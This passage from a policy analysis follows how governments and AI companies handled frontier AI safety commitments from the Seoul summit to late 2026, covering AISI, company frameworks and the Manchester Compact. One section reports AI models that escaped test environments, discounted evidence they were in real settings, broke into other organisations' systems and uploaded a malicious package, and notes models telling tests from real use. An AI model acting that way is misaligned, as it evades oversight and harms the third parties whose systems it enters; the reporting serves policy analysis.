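| Britain | Changed | Labour promises binding law | No frontier AI bill; a late clause in a cyber security bill | Yes | American pressure, with competition |
| Canada | Changed | AI bill in Parliament | Bill dies; later calls for a global safety board | Yes, at first | Competition; turnover affected the timing |
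| South Korea | Changed | AI Basic Act passed during a change of president | Act in force, with small fines | No | None; competition may explain the small fines |
| Germany | Changed | Resists binding rules on frontier models, then accepts them | Keeps them; seeks delay for high-risk systems | No | Competition |
| Japan | Changed | Governing party drafts duties with penalties | Law without penalties | Yes | Competition |
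| France | Same president | Resists binding rules on frontier models, then accepts them | Keeps them; seeks delay for high-risk systems | No | Competition |
| India | Same | Requires permission before release | Drops it within two weeks; no new AI law proposed in 2025 | Yes | Competition |
| Australia | Same | Proposes mandatory guardrails | Drops them | Yes | Competition |

Three of the five countries that changed leaders moved away from binding rules, and so did two of the three that kept the same leader. A change of leader thus predicts very little, and a change in the leader's party is an even worse predictor. The leader's party changed in Britain, Germany and South Korea, and only Britain moved away from binding rules.

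Competition fits the most cases, partly because it is the vaguest explanation. Nearly every government wants growth, so almost any decision to regulate less can look like a response to competition. The timing is better evidence for it, because American pressure could not have caused India's reversal or the French commission's report, both from March 2024, or Mario Draghi's criticism of EU rules that September.

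Britain is the only case where pressure from Washington best explains the change, judging by the reported reasons for the first delay, though ministers also feared losing investment.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

With eight cases, one or two judgements can change the result. Anthony Albanese remained Australia's prime minister after the 2025 election but replaced Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed the guardrails. If a new minister counts as turnover, four of the six countries with turnover moved away from binding rules, as did one of the two without it. Japan's first draft came from a party working group and was never government policy, so by a stricter standard Japan did not move. The result also depends on which rules are counted, since including the high-risk rules would put France and Germany among the countries that moved.

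DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed Western investors, on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. Japan passed its law and Australia dropped its guardrails after both events, so we also cannot tell from the timing whether their governments were responding to competition or to Washington.

Trump's return affected all eight countries, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. It may also have strengthened the competition for investment. Perrigo found that Trump's threats against Greenland and doubts about NATO had made European, Canadian and Indian delegates in New Delhi keener to build their own AI. A government that spends more on domestic AI because it fears dependence on America is responding to both Trump's return and the competition for investment.

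Separating the effects of elections from those of outside pressure would require a government that wanted a frontier AI law, had little to fear from Washington and had no AI industry to promote. None of these eight governments meets all three conditions.

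## Which safety projects survived the political change

The most reassuring account of the years after the Seoul summit is that names and speeches changed while governments kept paying for technical work on AI safety. Velasco and colleagues counted a shared scientific report, company safety commitments and new national institutes among the main achievements of the first two summits. All three still existed in late 2026, after most of the leaders who had agreed to them had left office.

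In February 2025, ministers took the word "safety" out of AISI's name. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security," its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in a statement quoted by the journalist Dan Raywood. Hogarth had good reason to reassure his staff and the companies that gave them access to models. But if he was right, the institute's researchers should have kept studying the same dangers with the same access to models, and enough time has passed to check whether they did.

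### The scientific report

The International AI Safety Report is the best evidence that safety work continued. Yoshua Bengio's writing group released an interim version for the Seoul summit, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in February 2026. Between the two full editions, the group published two shorter updates because a yearly report could not keep up with the technology. About a hundred independent experts wrote each full edition, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations.

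The findings of the International AI Safety Report did not become milder as the politics changed. According to the 2026 edition, models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. Several developers had also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

Government backing held up less well. TIME reported that the United States, which had supported the report's first edition, declined to support the second. Other governments kept supporting it. Australia's official copy of the November 2025 update, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), names Liming Zhu of the national science agency as the country's member of the advisory panel. Within weeks of that update, the Australian government dropped its plan for mandatory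 guardrails. The report recommends no policies, so a government can easily keep supporting it without acting on it.

### What AISI lost and kept

Peter Kyle announced on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, that AISI would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He called the changes "the logical next step" and said they would help to unleash AI and economic growth, according to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a copy of the announcement published by the trade body ADS. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Parliament that government had a responsibility to "defend our democratic way of life".

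AISI's remit changed along with its name. It gained a team on criminal misuse and closer ties with the national security agencies. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the UK government's original plans for the institute had included AI's effects on society. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that attention to bias had been "explicitly cut out", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He feared that a whole range of harms would go unaddressed.

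Severe risks stayed on the institute's agenda. In October 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, listed its subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and "risks from autonomous systems", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). "Risks from autonomous systems" is close to what officials in 2023 had called loss of control. Hogarth was therefore largely right from the point of view of people worried about catastrophe. But the renaming was a loss for those who had complained that Bletchley ignored present harms, and it took away one of the few things the early agenda had offered them.

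The AI Security Institute's budget also survived. The institute puts its funding at about £66 million a year and reports more than £15 million in research grants to outsiders. These sums are small next to what AI companies spend, but the budget pays for specialist staff, many of whom could earn more in industry.

The AI Security Institute's recent work looks much like what its founders had in mind. Its home page describes a comparison of the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have before a capability seen in a closed model becomes available to everyone. The institute also published a study in *Science* of how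 AI models persuade people, so it did not abandon all its research on social questions.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. It also notes that several other national institutes, and independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. No change of prime minister has interrupted this influence.

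### Seventeen days without new models

The fragile part of AISI's work was its access to unreleased models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation: "Because they're American companies". In response, Anthropic immediately limited the institute's access to its new model Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (Kommersant, 2026), which cites Politico. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

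The US reversed course on Britain's testing of AI models in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work. The interruption had lasted 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

Seventeen days is a short time, but leading developers now release models every few weeks, and pre-release testing is most useful in the days before release. The companies had complied with a foreign government's request, and AISI had no legal power to insist on access. British ministers had not cut its budget or told it to stop. The continuity view therefore holds for AISI's staff and research topics, but not for the access on which its best-known work depends.

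### The American institute and the network

The American counterpart went through a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told it to emphasize security, standards and American competitiveness, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. Cyber and biological risks remained part of its work. It went on to evaluate Chinese models, and its May 2026 agreements let it test models from more American developers than under Joe Biden.

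The new administration mocked talk of AI safety, but it kept the institute that Biden had created for it and gave it more to do. This supports the continuity view. It also suggests that the institute survived because officials could present tests for cyberweapons as national security, which the administration cared about, without having to defend them as AI safety.

The international network has found it harder to stay together. It began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was never a member. By July 2025, members had run three joint testing exercises. The third tested AI agents in several languages, including whether they leak sensitive information and how well they handle cyber security tasks. Members used the exercises mainly to study testing methods,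 because testers in different countries can get different results from the same model if they phrase the questions or judge the answers differently.

In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security". Shared methods are worth having, but the leaders at Seoul had hoped the network would help governments deal with severe risks. A measurement network can fully achieve its purpose even if no government acts on its results.

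### Which companies published a framework

The simplest requirement in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, and compliance can be checked for each company. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, assessed the sixteen original signatories that February and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed at least one part of their promises.

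Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The twelve include all the largest American developers. Three of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had frameworks before the Seoul summit, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, so at most nine of the twelve frameworks can be attributed to the summit.

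*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight companies published nothing. This figure matches METR's list and is probably not a separate count. The description is slightly harsh, because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, though neither document does what the Seoul text asked for. The other six companies had no framework of any kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI.

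All three Chinese signatories are among the six. However, seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed framework in 2025. Practice lagged behind, with only three of the thirteen Chinese developers in one survey having published the results of any risk evaluations.

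The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the latest check, graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. Seven of them had signed at Seoul. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published a framework two years after promising one.

| Count | Evidence up to | Signatories covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | 16 | Most missed at least one part of the promise |
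| METR | December 2025 | 20 | 12 published; 6 had nothing; 2 had other documents |
| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | 7 | 5 published; Mistral and Z.ai had not |

Mistral's case is odd because it hasn't published the safety framework it promised, even though it signed the EU's code of practice, which also calls for one. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why the framework remains unpublished.

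### Publishing a framework and following it

Outsiders can read a company's published framework, but it is much harder for them to check whether the company follows it. The Future of Life Institute lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress, but it relied partly on companies' own survey answers. No outside body has audited all of the frameworks.

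The nearest comparison is a study by Wang and colleagues, which scored 16 companies on their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, using what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some may have had good security they chose not to disclose, so the true figure could be higher.

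Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks themselves between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Their standard was demanding, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" at the points where a company would have to decide whether to stop.

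The most important promise the companies made at Seoul was to halt the development and release of models under certain conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Only six did both (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates). At the end of 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had a published policy that covered both parts of the promise.

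Several of the six then weakened it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions of Anthropic's policy. By July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, and its panel includes prominent advocates of them, so its grades deserve some caution, but the changes to the pledges are in the companies' own documents.

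The companies' reasoning has some merit. If one developer stops and the others carry on, a less careful developer will release the same dangerous model. The usual solution is a limit that binds everyone. Governments promised at Seoul to work on one, in the form of risk thresholds, but let the promise lapse. The companies therefore retreated from pausing partly because governments had not followed through.

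### Why some projects lasted

A project may have survived because it had its own budget, it had technical staff, companies found it useful, or politicians hardly noticed it. Comparing the surviving projects with risk thresholds, the only project that ended, helps in assessing these explanations.

| Project | Budget and staff | Useful to companies? | Politically visible? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
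| International AI Safety Report | Yes, with British support | A little | Not very | Continuing, without American backing |
| AISI | Yes | Yes, as a free and expert tester | Yes | Continuing, with a narrower remit and uncertain access |
| CAISI | Yes | Yes | Yes, until its renaming | Continuing, with more agreements |
| International network | Its members' | A little | No | Continuing under a new name |
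| Company frameworks | The companies' own | Yes, except for the promise to pause | No | Twelve published by December 2025; weaker pause pledges |
| Risk thresholds | None | No | No | Lapsed |

Low visibility can't be enough for a project to survive, because hardly anyone outside the field had heard of the thresholds and they disappeared anyway. Nor is it necessary, since Labour kept AISI, the best-known product of Sunak's summit. Politicians renamed the visible projects and removed the subjects most likely to cause an argument.

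Projects seem to have survived mainly because people were employed to continue them. Ending any of the projects that lasted would have meant telling someone to stop work. Nobody was employed to produce the thresholds, so governments could abandon them without making a decision. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there is only one failure to compare.

Usefulness to companies better explains which parts of projects survived than which projects did. Companies kept writing frameworks, which help them deal with regulators and customers, but weakened the promise to pause, which could be very expensive to keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a similar pattern in how companies carried out earlier promises. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

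### Survival without power

AISI's survival may not mean much, because it still cannot stop a model release. Ministers had several chances to give it that power. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister talked about growth and existing regulators but offered no new powers (the answer is on Parallel Parliament). AISI still had no statutory powers in November 2026, when its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham (the letter is on AISI's website).

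The United States government used this missing power that summer. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the Commerce Department used export control rules to order its suspension on national security grounds. Soon afterwards, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request so that officials could assess it, and released it publicly on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A test matters much more when the government can hold up the release until the test is done. The power came from trade law, though, and had nothing to do with the summits or the institute they had inspired.

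AISI probably has some influence. A developer that learns of a flaw before release has reasons to fix it, such as avoiding a scandal, even if nobody can force it to. The White House is also unlikely to have restricted the institute's access if its tests made no difference to anyone. The question remains unsettled because there is no public record of which models companies delayed, changed or withheld in response to AISI's findings, or which they released over its objections.

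Company frameworks have gained more legal force than the institute has. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, while stricter bills failed. The companies therefore largely wrote the standard they now have to meet. If a company may legally remove a promise to pause from its framework, a duty to follow the framework will not restore that promise.

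## Whether safety can return to the international agenda

At the Paris and New Delhi summits, governments signed texts that did not mention losing control of AI. The subject returned in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries called for mandatory testing of frontier models. On 9 November President Macron hosted the signing of a declaration that mentions loss of control. Three weeks later Andy Burnham promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

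The move away from severe risks was therefore not permanent, at least in what leaders say. But ministers also used strong language at Seoul, then let their promise on risk thresholds lapse.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" and draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. He argued that Britain was well placed to do this because it was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the EU, and worked with China, India and Brazil. Hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence".

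The plan acquired a name and some content on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the House of Commons committees. He hopes that G20 leaders will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it, which amount to the following:

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong, and intervene.
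- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Budget had set aside another £500 million, partly to test frontier AI and defend schools, hospitals and councils against cyberattacks.

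The guardrails revive much of the 2023–24 safety agenda. Governments at Bletchley had been cautious about loss of control, but Burnham put it first. The guardrails still contain no risk thresholds and do not specify what should happen to a model that fails an independent check. AISI could fill some of these gaps, since Burnham said it would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December 2026. This work has staff and a deadline, which the Seoul promise on thresholds lacked.

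### AISI's letter on AI that builds AI

Burnham based his warning on a four-page letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), dated 29 November, which he had asked them to publish. The letter concerns the use of AI to develop more capable AI. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the next day, explains how this process could reinforce itself. AI agents already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. Better agents do more of this work, which produces better models, which make better agents. Researchers would call the process recursive self-improvement if it no longer needed people at all.

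One danger is that AI could advance so quickly that dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, arrive before anyone has learned to measure them or built safeguards. Another is that as AI systems do more of the work, each generation has more influence on the next. AISI does not regard a runaway process as certain, and according to the primer, there are reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

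The companies have already handed a good deal of their research to AI. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), which summarises the letter, each OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete almost half of the research tasks that take several hours, without human help. At Anthropic, AI leads 26% of research and development, with people only supervising, up from below 1% in February. METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as a result.

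Burnham's timetable is slow if METR is right that AI progress has doubled in speed. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, gives November 2027 as the date of the Manchester summit, a year after the letter. In that year, models would make about as much progress as they used to make in two.

The letter also raises a problem for Burnham's guardrail on control. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes de Zoete and Burnikell as telling him that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts "as its developers intend". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Read literally, the guardrail requires something nobody can yet do. Negotiators could treat it as an aim, which would constrain no one, or as a condition developers must meet before going further, which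 would stop some of the most valuable work in the industry.

Burnham has not said which he intends. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was more direct and urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers know how to make it safe, according to *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement for the Future of Life Institute. Burnham called self-improving AI a "dangerous tipping point", but none of his guardrails includes such a limit.

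### A new leader or a summer of break-ins

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026. Within weeks, AI companies were admitting that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company told Claude models they were in a simulated test, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta's and Google's models also entered real companies' systems during tests (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN, August 2026; *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, The Indian Express, September 2026).

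| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's models leave a test environment and interact with RubyGems |
| 20 July | Burnham takes office |
| 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic discloses four break-ins |
| 21 September | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission call for control of frontier AI |
| September | Burnham presents his G20 plan at the United Nations |
| 9 November | Macron hosts the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security |
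| Late November | A cyberattack hits Britain's Department for Work and Pensions |
| 30 November | Burnham announces the four guardrails |

For Britain alone, these dates reveal little about cause, because the new prime minister took office at about the same time as most of the disclosures. Other countries provide a better test. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text of the September appeal, and the list of signatories posted there does not include Britain. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently been getting round test safeguards and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They cited these incidents as a reason to act, which is very direct evidence that the incidents helped prompt the appeal.

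Several of them had held office since before the Bletchley summit, including Pedro Sánchez of Spain, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Anthony Albanese of Australia. The clearest shift was in Australia, where Albanese's government dropped its plan for mandatory guardrails in December 2025 and he signed a call for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" nine months later.

France had the same president, Emmanuel Macron, when it hosted the summit whose statement omitted severe risks and when it hosted the Paris Call 21 months later. The Call's text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers misuse in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as misalignment and loss of control.

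Burnham's own account also suggests that he did not come to power determined to revive AI safety. He admitted that he had at first needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister, and said the issue's importance had changed astonishingly during his four months in office, according to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site ENIKOS. Some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked the remark on WhatsApp. By 30 November he could also point to a domestic incident, the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI.

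The incidents therefore explain the revival better than the change of prime minister does, but they were not the only cause. Politicians also take less of a risk in calling for rules when the industry is asking for them. The September call refers to warnings from "leading scientists and executives", and AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations for regulation two days after the call was published. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN that, if managed poorly, AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI also proposed on-site inspectors to test their systems, according to Brakel, who welcomed this but warned governments against shielding the companies from liability in return.

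Burnham added the G20 as a forum for AI safety. Britain was due to chair it in 2027 whoever was prime minister, but another leader might have used the year to focus on trade or growth.

If fear of incidents brought safety back to the agenda, it could drop off again after a year without them. Signing a declaration also requires little of a government. Albanese has not yet had to show that he would require in Australia the testing he asked for at the United Nations.

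### The Paris Call, the United Nations and Geneva

Burnham is not the only leader offering a way to an agreement, and the alternatives differ in what they could achieve.

| Route | Who takes part | What it can decide | Where severe risks rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 summit in Manchester, November 2027 | Large economies, including the US and China | A joint text that binds nobody | First, if Britain gets its way |
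| Paris Call | Nine governments and a group of AI companies, without the US or China | Voluntary promises; a common framework for testing | High |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 member states | Little; it has a mandate for one more meeting | One subject among many |
| UN scientific panel | Independent experts | Findings, without policy recommendations | High in its July 2026 findings |
| Geneva summit, 21–22 June 2027 | Governments, companies and civil society, invited by Switzerland | A voluntary declaration, if it follows earlier summits | Unclear |

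The Paris Call has the most detailed promises. Developers agreed to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, where self-improving AI would emerge. They also agreed to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and agreed to publish test results in a common format, leaving out anything sensitive. But developers did not promise to use the shutdown methods they build. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration lacks teeth, and also notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. At Seoul, companies had at least promised to stop under conditions they would define themselves.

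Support for the Paris Call was still growing when governments published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on the day of the call, lists six governments. The Dutch copy, published the next morning, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and includes the word "verification" in the list of urgent priorities, where the Canadian copy does not. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

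Every country has a seat at the United Nations, including those that expect to use frontier AI but not build it. The UN is therefore a good place to establish what the risks are, as the scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues describe did in July. The leaders who signed the September call wanted the UN to go further, and asked member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

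This brought thresholds back into an appeal by national leaders, two years after Seoul. Crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting, so the idea is more modest than a limit and may be easier to agree on. Governments would have to decide in advance only which results are alarming enough that they should talk, rather than which models are too dangerous.

Geneva will host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley, and Switzerland made its plans before most of the autumn's appeals. At the UN dialogue in July, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said that AI governance must put people at the centre, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The government outlined the summit on 12 August, as SWI swissinfo.ch's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports. As in New Delhi, wide participation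 and a focus on people do not guarantee that severe risks will be discussed on the main stage. Switzerland could still change its programme. The summit would be a natural place to try out AISI's standards on a larger group of countries, since it comes five months before Manchester.

### Washington and Beijing

The G20 is both a promising and a difficult forum because its members include the two AI superpowers, the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs both countries' support.

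On 1 September, before a G20 meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said that the United States would ask members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, observes that the United States was proposing no rules of its own while asking other countries not to create a body that could write them. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

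There are some openings. Earlier that month Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes divisions within the administration. Burnham's choice of the word "guardrails" may help him, and four general principles do not require a new institution. The danger is that Britain will win American support by keeping the compact vague, as India did with the New Delhi declaration.

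Trump's condition about China is the harder problem. Each power can say it would accept limits if it could be sure the other had too, but neither can currently check. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware verification, which uses the chips themselves to confirm what a data centre is doing. That investment doesn't require a diplomatic breakthrough first, and British officials are already exploring what their country's hardware expertise could contribute.

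The United States and China might also reach an understanding without Britain. In mid-September the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's coming meeting with Xi Jinping. A narrow deal between the two countries, for example on reporting dangerous incidents, would probably do more for safety than a broad text with 20 signatories that included neither of them. Burnham's compact could then extend the deal to other countries.

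Politico called a group that goes ahead without them a "coalition of the willing". Its members could share test results, agree on common standards, and require developers to meet those standards before selling AI in their markets. American developers might accept this requirement if the coalition included the EU. It still wouldn't cover Chinese models that can be freely downloaded, and neither would a British law.

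### Asking abroad for what Britain does not require at home

Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Seeking agreement first is defensible. Ministers fear that developers would withhold their models from a country that regulated alone, and a common standard would remove that risk. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, also wants testing before release to become the norm, which would require more than one country to adopt it.

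But a G20 text cannot take the place of law. Politico compares Burnham's ambition with Gordon Brown's in 2009, when he last chaired the group for Britain and rallied rich countries behind tougher financial regulation. Brown's G20 set up the Financial Stability Board, which has no legal power over banks. Its standards mattered because governments wrote them into their own laws. The comparison is encouraging because it shows that a forum without powers can create a lasting institution, but discouraging because the 2009 effort had the support of the United States and involved governments that were ready to legislate.

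Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check what developers are doing, but AISI, the body he is offering to the rest of the world, still depends on those developers for access to their models. Other governments could fairly ask why they should require what Britain does not. The delay also makes British law depend on decisions in Washington and Beijing that may never come.

### Signs of a lasting return

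The first evidence should come from AISI's standards. General guidance to manage risks responsibly would add little to what was agreed in Seoul, but a standard that specifies a test, what result is too dangerous and what the developer must do if a model reaches it would give governments a specific proposal to accept or refuse. The United States will chair the leaders' meeting in Miami, and the text agreed there will show whether it can accept even a sentence on human control.

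The programme in Geneva will reveal more than the number of signatures about whether interest in safety has spread beyond the governments that led its revival. It will have spread if the main sessions cover loss of control and ministers leave with work to finish by a fixed date, but not if researchers are again presenting their findings in nearby hotels.

Britain could show that it is serious before the Manchester summit by publishing a draft law that gives AISI a right of access to models. Australia could do the same by reviving the guardrails it dropped. Funding would be another useful sign, especially if governments paid for a permanent staff for the compact, because the next G20 host would then have to dismiss those staff to end the work.

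Some likely successes would be much weaker evidence that safety had returned to the agenda. A long list of signatories, a declaration that humans must stay in control, or another renamed network of institutes could appear even if only the language had changed. So could American and Chinese signatures, unless the text specified what either government had to do.

The most convincing sign that safety had returned to the agenda would be a delayed product. An independent tester would find that a finished model exceeded a limit governments had set in advance, and the developer would hold it back while its competitors held back theirs.
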